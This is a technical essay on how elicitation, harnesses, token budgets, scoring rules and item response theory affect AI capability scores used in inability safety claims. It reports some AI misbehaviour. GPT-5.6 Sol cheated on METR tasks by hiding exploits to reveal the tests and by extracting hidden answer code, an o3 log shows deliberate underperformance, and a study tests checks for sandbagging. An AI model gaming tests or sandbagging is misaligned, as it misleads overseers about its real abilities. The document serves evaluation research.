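ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an AI agent has to work out without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people need. The benchmark provides an unusually clean measurement of how a harness affects scores, although it doesn't test dangerous capability. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two best scores on the same day in September 2026 for the same model on the same hidden games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

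The lower score comes from the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, replacing the older part of a long conversation with a summary. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
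|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of effort changes the score by 45 points under the Standard harness but by only about three under the adapter. The higher score also cost less to obtain, at about $19,000 versus $26,000, so a small evaluation budget doesn't explain the lower one.

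OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect for an earlier model in July. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% once OpenAI's engineers turned on retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's later runs of Astra support the same conclusion.

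The gap differs between models, so an analyst could not correct for it by subtracting a constant. With both models at maximum effort, changing the harness raised Sol's score by about 1.4 in log-odds and Astra's by about 3.7. The comparison is rough because the two pairs of runs used different sets of games and because the log-odds scale is stretched near 100%. Still, a correction based on Sol would have badly underestimated Astra's gain.

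Comparing scores from different harnesses can produce the opposite error. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including through TNW's own coverage, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. An analyst who put those two numbers on one capability scale would credit the model with an improvement that came partly from the harness.

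ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses because it regards them as answering different questions. The Standard harness compares providers under identical conditions, and the adapter measures what a model does with the features its provider built for it. A claim that a model lacks a capability requires the adapter result, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in its own products and a malicious user would get them by default.

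Not every change of scaffold matters this much. In February, METR (2026) checked whether its general-purpose scaffolds were lowering its measurements of models' *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, which their makers had tuned for coding. Claude Code beat METR's own scaffold in 50.7% of random resamplings of the data and Codex in 14.5%, so neither showed a clear advantage. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed the result. METR tested only two models, but a plausible reading is that further tuning adds little once a scaffold lets the model keep track of its work, while a scaffold that takes away the model's memory can eliminate most of its score.

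### Budgets that favour older models

The gap in measured capability between small and large token budgets tends to grow with each model generation. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, increasing the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised the frontier time horizon on short hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI uses a stricter horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

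AISI found that the tokens an agent needs for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. This lowers a strong model's score more than a weak one's, because only the strong model could have completed those tasks.

Published numbers make this kind of mismatch easy to create. AISI's earlier results on short hacking tasks used 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what its network ranges allow. Raising the budget on the ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, according to AISI. Pairing the low-budget benchmark scores with the high-budget range results compresses the capability scores of the strongest models and makes the fitted slope too steep. The steeper slope would still predict correctly for a candidate whose gap between low-budget and high-budget performance followed the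 trend, but it would underestimate a candidate that made a sudden jump in its ability to use large budgets.

Larger token budgets don't help on every benchmark. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual limit. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

### When the treatment of cheating decides the result

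A model can reach the right answer by a method the evaluator forbade. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

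Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's usual rule, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several of the longest tasks. Counting the runs with cheating as successes gave more than 270 hours. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same set of runs. METR considers none of them a robust measurement.

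Counting a run as a failure when the model cheats gives the lowest score, which is not the cautious choice for an inability claim. When a model reads the answer, the run doesn't show whether it could have found the answer honestly, so this rule may score a capable model as incapable. The rule also affects models unevenly, because some cheat more than others. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on its simple ReAct scaffold. If the anchored models seldom cheated, the rule lowers the candidate's score but barely changes theirs, so the candidate ends up elicited less well than the models that define the curve.

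The analyst should choose a rule based on what the anchor study counts as success. In a network exercise, finding an unintended hole in the simulated company is arguably a success, since a real attacker would use it. Reading the scorer's answer file is not, because no such file exists outside the test. Kirgis and colleagues reject the view that "a win is a win", because a benchmark is supposed to predict behaviour elsewhere and a shortcut may stop working if the environment changes slightly. That is a good reason to exclude shortcuts from the benchmark score, but it doesn't justify treating them as proof of weakness. It is safer to place the candidate on the curve under both rules, and to treat the inability claim as unsupported if only one rule keeps the prediction under the threshold.

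METR eventually concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result.

### When novices do the eliciting

In a human trial, elicitation depends on the participants. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, but usage over the eight weeks still ranged from almost no tokens to 1.4 million. Forty percent of the people with AI access never uploaded an image, though much laboratory troubleshooting depends on what a sample looks like. Participants with AI access got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled to get accurate, task-specific output for molecular cloning. Heavier use had an odds ratio of 1.39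 for success in cell culture, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so the trial did not establish whether more use helps.

Benchmarks, by contrast, pose questions that experts wrote in technical language. The anchor outcome should partly reflect the resulting gap, since a real novice would have the same trouble. The curve can account for the gap as long as novices stay equally unskilled with the models, but Hong and colleagues expect novices to improve as people grow familiar with the tools and interfaces get better. They caution against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk. If the outcomes in the worked data set had come from human trials, and practice had since raised users' odds of success by half, the chance of success for the candidate at 7 would rise from 75% to 82%, which is equivalent to under-eliciting its benchmark score by about 1.4 points.

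### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct way to match elicitation is to run every model, anchored and candidate, with the same scaffold, tools, budget, number of attempts, safeguard settings and scoring rules. The main burden is time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how evaluators test one model. They choose a scaffold on a small development set, launch six runs per task, check whether the token budget was sufficient, and have several people review the runs flagged for cheating. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Repeating it for each anchored model multiplies the time needed, and some of those models may no longer be available.

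Identical settings also don't guarantee equal elicitation, as McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge about their own shared set-up. METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with one of METR's scaffolds and GPT-5 with the other. Evaluators could instead give each model the same number of engineering days and keep the best set-up found for it on the development tasks. If they can't give every model equal effort, the candidate should get the larger share.

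A cheaper remedy is a *bridging run*, in which evaluators test a few models under both set-ups and measure the gap. Suppose three anchored models score 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 points higher under the anchor study's set-up than under the benchmark's. The average gap is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The candidate, measured only under the benchmark's set-up, moves from 7 to 8.5. Its own gap may differ from the average, and the standard error for one new model is

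0.5 × √(1 + 1/3) = 0.58

With three models, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.3, so the corrected score lies between 6.0 and 11.0 and the predicted outcome between 69% and 91%, before counting any scatter around the curve. Ten bridging models with the same spread would narrow the predicted outcome to between 77% and 87%. Two or three bridging models can show that a gap exists, but they can't measure it precisely enough to support a claim with a thin margin.

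When METR (2026) moved to new evaluation software and a new set of tasks in January, it re-estimated time horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The new values generally fell within the old intervals. METR left out the other models for reasons that included withdrawal by their developers and the need for heavy changes to the scaffold. The old and new figures are compatible overall, but because the software and the tasks changed together, the comparison can't separate their effects.

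When there is no bridge, the analyst can add the gap to the equation as an unknown δ:

log-odds = −1 + 0.3 × (score + δ)

The analyst then gives δ a *prior*, a probability distribution over the values that seem plausible before any data on this model exist. If the prior for the candidate at 7 has a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 0.75, the central prediction rises from 75% to just over 80%. The standard error of the prediction grows only from 0.54 to 0.59, so most of the effect comes from the shift in the centre. A prior with a mean of zero would leave out this shift and would usually be the wrong choice, because evaluators more often fail to bring out an ability than bring out one that isn't there.

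This remedy takes almost no compute, but the anchor data cannot correct a bad prior. When the margin is thin, the choice of the prior's mean largely determines the verdict. A developer should therefore say where the mean came from, ideally bridging runs on similar models, and report the smallest δ that would overturn the claim, which is 0.95 for this candidate.

Reading the logs, the full records of what the model did, can reveal why a score is low. Kirgis and colleagues tried this on τ-Bench Airline, where agents handle simulated airline customers. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed and that stronger agents failed relatively more often, had language models judge whether each result deserved to fail, and checked the verdicts by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were faulty, with contradictory policies, ambiguous instructions, or errors in the database or grading. Without them, the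 average share of tasks that agents solved five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that the agents passed less than 2% of the faulty tasks by this measure, so the faults had capped the score at about 50%. Such a cap lowers strong models' scores most, which matters when the candidate is stronger than every anchored model.

Logs can also show refusals that the scorer counted as failures, runs cut off by the token limit, and deliberate underperformance. In one log, OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because a good result would bring a penalty. Reading logs is slow because a single run can fill millions of tokens, and the language models that do most of the reading make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that money is better spent on reading a few logs closely than on additional runs. When the claim is that the candidate model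 lacks a capability, its failed runs deserve close reading first, because any failure caused by a missing tool or a refusal is a reason to rerun the task before using the curve to make a prediction.

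## Placing different benchmarks on one capability scale

The worked data set gives each of its six models a capability score between −5 and 5, as if all six had been tested on the same benchmarks. Real anchored models seldom share a full set of benchmarks. The oldest may have results only on benchmarks where every current model scores near 100%, while the candidate has results on benchmarks that did not exist when the first anchor study ran. An analyst can't directly compare 90% on an old benchmark with 30% on a new one, and the model that scored 30% may well be the stronger one. *Scale linking* places benchmarks taken by different sets of models on one capability scale, using the models that took more than one of them. The standard tool is *item response theory*, which psychologists developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

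### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory works with single questions, or *items*. It gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b* on the same scale, and assumes that only the gap between them affects the chance of success. The simplest version is

log-odds of success = θ − *b*

A model then has an even chance on an item whose difficulty equals its ability, and each extra point of ability multiplies its odds by about 2.7 on every item. This version is too rigid, because some items separate strong models from weak ones sharply and others, such as badly worded questions, hardly do. The *two-parameter model* therefore multiplies the gap by a third number, the item's *discrimination* *a*:

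log-odds of success = *a* × (θ − *b*)

A model one point above an item's difficulty has a 62% chance of success if *a* is 0.5 and an 88% chance if *a* is 2. If *a* is 0, every model has a 50% chance and the item provides no information about ability.

Nobody observes θ, *a* or *b* directly, so software estimates them together by searching for the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It calculates that probability by multiplying the probabilities of the individual answers, which is valid only if the answers are independent given the abilities and item parameters.

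The second parameter, discrimination, does seem necessary for modelling language models' answers. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of 192 models to eight benchmarks of safe behaviour. Discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the equal-discrimination version on all eight. Adding a parameter for lucky guesses rarely improved the fit, but it may matter more for multiple-choice questions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), which covers versions of the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU in several languages, reports that each added parameter, including the one for guessing, usually improved the fit.

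The model also shows why old benchmarks can't place a new candidate on the scale. An item's information about a candidate's ability is *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*), where *P* is the candidate's chance of passing the item. The product *P* × (1 − *P*) is 0.25 when *P* is 50% and about 0.03 when *P* is 97%. An evaluator would therefore need roughly nine times as many items if the candidate almost always passes them as if it passes them half the time.

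### Linking two tests through shared models

The same equation works for a whole benchmark if the share of tasks solved replaces the chance of success and the benchmark has a single difficulty and slope. Suppose the two strongest models in the worked data set were tested on both an older and a newer benchmark, and the candidate was tested only on the newer one.

| Model | Older benchmark (log-odds) | Newer benchmark (log-odds) |
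|---|---|---|
| First shared model | 82% (1.5) | 23% (−1.2) |
| Second shared model | 92% (2.5) | 40% (−0.4) |
| Candidate | not taken | 60% (0.4) |

The analyst first sets the older benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 0.5. Dividing the shared models' log-odds on that benchmark by the slope gives them capabilities of 3 and 5. On the newer benchmark, their log-odds differ by 0.8 over those two points of capability, so its slope is 0.4. The second shared model has log-odds of −0.4 there, which puts it one point below the capability needed to score 50%, so the newer benchmark's difficulty is 6. The candidate's log-odds of 0.4 on the newer benchmark put it one point above that difficulty, at 7.

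The candidate's position depends heavily on the shared models. If the second shared model had scored 35% on the newer benchmark instead of 40%, the slope would fall to 0.29, the difficulty would rise to 7.1, and the candidate's position would be 8.5. The calibration curve would then predict 82% of steps, which is above the 80% harm threshold. If the second shared model had scored 45%, the candidate's position would be 6.2 and the prediction would be 70%. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a score near 40% has a standard error of about five points, so chance variation in one shared model's score is enough to change the verdict. Using more shared models, and having each take more benchmarks, makes the link between benchmarks more stable.

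### Fixing the zero and the unit

The older benchmark's difficulty of 0 and slope of 0.5 were arbitrary choices. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is halved and every slope is doubled. If the analyst had given the older benchmark a slope of 1, the candidate would be at 3.5 instead of 7 and the calibration curve would have a slope of 0.6 instead of 0.3, but the prediction would still be 75%.

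Analysts choose the scale by convention. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1. A model's capability score is therefore its expected log-odds of answering a WinoGrande question correctly. They put GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) at 2.65, which corresponds to 93% on WinoGrande, and the original GPT-4 at 1.60, or 83%.

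The choice of convention causes problems only when someone mixes two fits. A capability score from one fit doesn't belong on a calibration curve built from another, even if both used the same software and the same convention. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that its published scores may shift slightly when new results come in, even for models whose own data haven't changed. The analyst has to refit the calibration curve whenever the linking changes.

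### 1,324 scores, 38 benchmarks

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch and Google DeepMind, used this approach on a large collection of public results. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They took scores from Epoch's database and dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. This left 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs.
2. They assumed that each score follows the two-parameter equation, with one capability per model and one difficulty and one slope per benchmark. That makes 255 unknowns.
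3. They set every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1, then let an optimiser adjust them to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A penalty on large parameter values, with a strength of 0.1, keeps poorly measured parameters from drifting to extremes.
4. They fixed the zero and the unit with WinoGrande.

They used benchmark totals rather than single items because many benchmarks publish only totals. This lets them include more benchmarks but has drawbacks. For example, splitting one benchmark arbitrarily into two halves would roughly double its weight. Many of the scores also come from outside sources that didn't use the same scaffold for every model, so the elicitation gaps described earlier affect the capability scores.

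The model fits the scores reasonably well. It explains 81% of the variance on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line clipped at 0 and 100% made almost no difference in cross-validation, and neither did using another reference benchmark. When Ho and colleagues dropped random subsets of benchmarks 100 times, the median estimate of progress was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 in the full data. This stability supports using the scale to study trends, but a claim that a model lacks a capability depends on that model's position, which could shift a good deal even if the average trend stayed the same.

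The error bars are also unsuitable for a safety claim. Each one shows how far one model's capability can move before the fit becomes 5% worse. This measures how sensitive the fit is, but it doesn't give the probability that the capability lies in any given range, so an analyst can't use it to calculate a prediction bound.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's public index now uses a Bayesian version of the model, which does produce probabilities. A Bayesian fit starts from a prior distribution for each unknown and returns a distribution over the values still plausible after seeing the data. According to its methodology, Epoch gives capabilities and difficulties flat priors from −50 to 50. The slopes share a prior, and the model estimates its spread from the data. If a benchmark has few scores, its estimated slope therefore stays close to what is typical of the others.

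The new version also treats noise more realistically. Each benchmark has its own noise level σ, and a model with expected score μ has a standard deviation of

2σ × √(μ(1 − μ))

This equals σ at an expected score of 50% and 0.6σ at 90%. A five-point miss therefore counts more near the top of a benchmark than in the middle, and more on a benchmark with consistent results than on an erratic one.

A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. The earlier rule counted benchmarks regardless of score, so a model with four scores near zero could qualify, even though such scores provide little more than an upper bound on its ability.

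Epoch fixes the scale during fitting by making the difficulties sum to 0 and the geometric mean of the slopes equal 1. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The published score is the mean of a model's distribution, with an interval that contains the middle 90%. The two reference models have no interval because Epoch measures every other position from theirs. If GPT-5 is one of an analyst's anchored models, its missing interval doesn't mean that its ability is known exactly. The analyst needs the uncertainty in the distance between the candidate and each anchored model, and can get it only from the joint distribution of all the scores.

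A benchmark's slope on this scale shows how precisely it measures capability. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. Near the middle, a five-percentage-point change in score from luck would shift a model's estimated capability by about 2.5 index points if it had taken only WeirdML and by about 1 if it had taken only ARC-AGI. But ARC-AGI's steeper slope gives it a narrower range, since models more than about ten points away from 145 score close to 0 or 100%.

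### Tying the scale to human working time

An index value of 150 has no meaning by itself. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, give the scale a human unit by tying item difficulty to the time a person needs for the task. They fitted the two-parameter model to single tasks, using pass or fail results for many models and agents on METR's tasks and four other benchmarks. About 51% of the possible model-task pairs had a result. METR has time estimates from people with relevant expertise for its 170 tasks, so the researchers could regress the logarithm of human time on estimated difficulty:

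log(human time) = slope × *b* + intercept

The line accounted for 81% of the variance, and each additional unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by about 2.26. The line then provided estimates of human time for tasks where nobody had measured it. A model has an even chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, so the line also converts a model's ability into a human time.

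They checked the line on Cybench, a set of professional hacking puzzles with records of how long the first human solver took. For 92.3% of the tasks, the predicted time was between half and twice the actual time. The fit explained only 45% of the variance, though, so it predicts the general time scale of the tasks more reliably than the differences among them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the line's predictions matched the annotators' rough time categories better than estimates from Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2 did.

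The newest models are tied to the time scale less directly than these figures suggest. In the data, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the Claude 4 and 4.5 models have no results on METR's tasks. Their position on the scale comes from other benchmarks, mostly SWE-bench Verified, which were also run on some older models that have METR results. Liu and colleagues find that the length of solvable tasks doubles about every six months, and describe this as independent support for METR's trend. The newer models' results are independent of METR, but the time scale comes from METR's annotations.

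Converting capability scores to log-hours doesn't change any prediction of anchor outcomes, because the scores are linear in the logarithm of time. The time unit mainly helps readers such as regulators, who can picture a 20-hour task more easily than a score of 7. The ranking of models still depends on which benchmarks are included. Liu and colleagues rank Claude 4.5 Opus above Gemini 3 Pro and note that Epoch ranked them the other way round, probably because the two projects used different benchmarks.

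### One number for many skills

In the two-parameter item response model, a language model with higher ability is more likely to answer any given item correctly. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) makes this point and adds that real language models differ systematically in which items they do relatively well on.

The same paper handles this by placing models and items on a map, where a model is more likely to succeed on the items near it. Psychologists use the term *differential item functioning* when an item is harder for one group of test-takers than for another group of equal overall ability. For AI models, each group is often a family of models from one developer.

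Ho and colleagues found such a pattern in their prediction errors. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted from its capability score and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They also cite an analysis of nearly the same data in which two components explained most of the variance. The first was general capability, and the second was a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which its author named "Claudiness".

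How much information a single score loses depends on what the benchmarks measure. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures for the results of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. A single general ability predicted held-out answers fairly well, giving a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one about 90% of the time. Adding a separate ability for each benchmark raised this to 95%. A single scale fits safe behaviour much less well. In the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, one factor explained only 47% of the variance between models and three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so models that scored high on one benchmark tended to score low on another.

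Hardy and colleagues also found that items on the leaderboard stayed correlated after accounting for ability, although the fitting method assumes they don't. The models aren't independent test-takers either, because many are fine-tuned or merged versions of a few base models. Treating them as independent makes the fit look more precise than it is and gives the largest model families too much influence on the scale.

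A general capability score can wrongly support an inability claim when the candidate is unusually good at the skill the anchor study tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may receive low index scores despite being very capable in their field. Suppose the candidate with a general score of 7 would score 8 on cybersecurity alone. On the same calibration curve, its predicted outcome rises from 75% to just over 80%, and the claim fails.

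One remedy is to build the scale from benchmarks in the relevant field. Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity index includes benchmarks that the general index leaves out. But a field index can use as few as two benchmarks, which makes it noisier than the general index.

Another remedy is to estimate several abilities at once. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilds the index with separate axes for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, agentic capabilities and older question-answering tests. Four of its ten fitting runs converged on a second solution that placed the human comparison groups slightly differently, enough to move some forecasts by months or years. The anchor studies also provide too little data to calibrate four axes. A calibration curve with four slopes and an intercept would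 use five of the six data points, leaving one to estimate the scatter.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) object to item response theory more broadly, because its parameters depend strongly on which models and benchmarks are in the data. They wrote 18 rubrics that rate what a task demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, from 0 to 5 and above. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 tasks. A task's rating stays the same when new models appear, and a model's profile doesn't depend on other models' results. But the analyst has to trust the rubrics, and would still need to reduce 18 abilities to one or two before fitting a curve to six outcomes.

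### Benchmarks that every model fails

The newest benchmarks are the most likely to separate the candidate from its predecessors, but their difficulty is the hardest to estimate. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates it, because most scores fall on the flat bottom of the curve. With scores this low, one problem can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the models at 3 and 5 solve 1 and 2 problems of a 50-problem benchmark. The arithmetic used earlier gives a difficulty of 13.9. If the stronger model had solved one more problem, the difficulty would be 9.8. If it had solved one fewer, the two scores would be equal, the slope would be zero, and the difficulty would have no finite value.

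The same thing happens with single items. If every model fails an item, raising its estimated difficulty always improves the fit, so the estimate grows without limit. The discrimination estimate also grows without limit if an item perfectly separates strong models from weak ones. Liu and colleagues therefore leave out the Cybench tasks that no model solved. Leaving them out is sensible for estimating human times, but it discards the tasks that matter most to an inability claim, and a candidate model that solved one would get no credit for it.

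Priors keep these estimates finite, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much they help. They split their models into two halves, fitted each separately, and looked at the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. On AdvBench and HarmBench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, those items kept only 28% and 38% of their discrimination in the second half without priors, compared with 68% and 76% with priors. Even with well over a hundred models, item parameters are unstable unless the analyst constrains them.

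When a benchmark's difficulty is estimated too high, the direction of the resulting error depends on which models were tested on it. If only the candidate did well, the fit overstates the candidate's capability, which is the safe mistake. If the strongest anchored model did well and the candidate wasn't tested, the fit overstates the anchored model's capability, and the calibration curve predicts too little for the candidate.

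### Scores that developers choose to publish

Selective reporting can inflate an anchored model's score in the same way. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish the results that make a model look good, so it runs some benchmarks itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards. If selective reporting had raised the score of the strongest model in the worked data set from 5 to 6, the refitted curve would predict 72% instead of 75% for the candidate at 7.

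To look for such inflation, Ho and colleagues sorted recent benchmarks into those that at least one large developer had reported and those that none had, then estimated every model's capability from each group. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to two or three months of progress at their estimated rate. Random splits of the benchmarks produced differences of that size fairly often (p-values between 0.1 and 0.37), so the researchers found no clear evidence of inflation. But the test compares groups of benchmarks, so it could miss cases where a developer published a benchmark for one model and dropped it for the next.

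A developer may also benefit from high scores when it launches a model but from low scores when it argues in a safety case that the model is too weak to be dangerous. Leaving out the model's best cybersecurity result would lower its capability score.

A model may also hold back, and item-level data can sometimes expose this. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones produces a pattern of answers that is improbable for its estimated ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were under evaluation and should behave with maximum caution. A check for improbable patterns, set to flag 10% of honest models, caught at least 80% of the runs in which this instruction applied to only some items. When it applied to every item, the check caught only 35%, because the answers resembled those of an ordinary model at a different ability level. Comparing the result with an earlier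 ability estimate for the same model caught 84% of those runs. A model that has always underperformed to the same degree across all items would pass both checks, and its capability score would be too low.

### A refit that reversed a ranking

In February 2026, a forecaster tried to predict METR's time horizons for two new models, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The forecaster added four recent benchmarks to Epoch's data and refitted the scale on ten benchmarks of agentic work or difficult reasoning. They then related the capability scores to the time horizons of eight models that METR had already measured.

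Codex had three published scores and Opus, the other new model, had four. The only benchmark they shared was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, where Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%. The comparison therefore depended on the fit's difficulty estimates for the other benchmarks. Opus scored extremely high on ARC-AGI-2, which had the highest estimated difficulty of the ten, and its predicted time horizon was far above that of Codex. The forecaster distrusted this gap, suspecting that both developers had published their most flattering results, and guessed time horizons of about 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

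Shortly afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores, including an outstanding one on ARC-AGI-2. Refitting with the new model made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro look harder. Codex had a SWE-Bench Pro score and Opus did not, and the refit moved Codex slightly ahead, although neither model's own scores had changed. Gemini took the lead with a predicted 11 hours, but the forecaster expected this to be too high because Gemini's predecessor had fallen 18.5% short of its fitted value.

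The second ranking may not be right either, since it rests on the same seven scores for the two models and one more release could change it again. An analyst can leave out one benchmark or linking model at a time and report whether the candidate ever crosses the harm threshold. A better fix is to run the candidate and every anchored model that is still available on the same benchmarks. For the worked data set, five benchmarks would take 35 runs, which would cost little compared with a single anchor study. If Codex and Opus had both taken ARC-AGI-2 and SWE-Bench Pro, a change in the difficulty of either benchmark would have moved both models' estimates in the same direction, and the gap between them would have depended mostly on their own results.

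## Fitting the relation between capability score and outcome

Once every model has a score on one scale, the analyst can fit the calibration curve. For the worked data set, a few lines of arithmetic gave log-odds = −1 + 0.3 × score. Telling whether such a line would predict the outcome for a seventh model is much harder. Machine learning researchers have tested relations of this kind on dozens or thousands of models, but their outcomes were cheap benchmarks. Medical statisticians have worked for decades on a similar problem with expensive outcomes.

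### Observational scaling laws

An ordinary scaling law relates a model's performance to the computing power spent on training it. It applies to one family of models, which a developer trains by the same recipe at several sizes, and it often rests on only three to five of them. Families differ in how efficiently they turn computing power into ability, so one curve doesn't fit them all. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replaced computing power with quantities that anyone can calculate from benchmark scores. Their method has four steps:

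1. They collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.
2. They extracted *principal components*, which are weighted sums of the benchmark scores. The weights of the first component make it vary as much as possible between models, and each later component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. The first accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%.
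3. They fitted the accuracy on a target task as *h* / (1 + exp(−(α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃))), where each S is a component and *h* is a ceiling between 0.8 and 1. In most cases the best ceiling was 1.
4. They fitted this curve to 47 weaker models, none trained with more computing power than Llama-2 7B, and used it to predict the other 30.

With a ceiling of 1, the equation in step 3 is the same as the line for the worked data set, but with three slopes instead of one. It uses log-odds only for the outcome. The components come from raw percentages, so a rise from 50% to 55% counts as much as a rise from 90% to 95%.

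The method did well on tasks such as unscrambling words, which earlier work had called emergent because accuracy seemed to jump suddenly at a certain scale. Data from models that scored only slightly above chance were often enough to forecast where accuracy would rise sharply in stronger models, and the errors were much smaller than with training compute as the predictor. Ruan and colleagues also used simple question-and-answer benchmarks to predict scores on two benchmarks of AI agents. They held out the top 10% of models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one agent benchmark and GPT-4 on the other. The predictions were accurate, but there were very few of them.

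The researchers made some of their choices after looking at the data. On two arithmetic tasks, the standard cut-off left many near-perfect models in the fitting set, which made the prediction trivial, so they lowered the cut-off to a quarter. To guard against overfitting, they published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. They report that the curves still predicted accurately. A claim that a model can't do something needs this kind of test, in which the predictions are made before the outcomes exist.

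A developer with six anchor studies can't copy the method directly. Ruan and colleagues suggest evaluating 10 to 20 models for a low-cost version of their analysis, and the smallest set they list has eight. With six outcomes, three predictors unrelated to the outcome would still explain, on average, 3/5 of the variance.

### Model size behind the scores

If one component explains most of the variation between models, it might measure something simpler than ability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2025) argues that it is mostly a proxy for model size. Kearns ran a standard factor analysis on 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 19 reasoning tasks. One dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained, and the logarithm of parameter count explained about 47% of the variance in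 that factor.

This is a strong link, but more than half of the variance has other causes, such as the quality of the training data. So the factor partly tracks size, but calling it a proxy for size somewhat overstates the link.

Kearns's alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, puts size into the equations:

capability = *w* × log(parameters) + remainder

task score = weighted sum of the capabilities + error specific to the task

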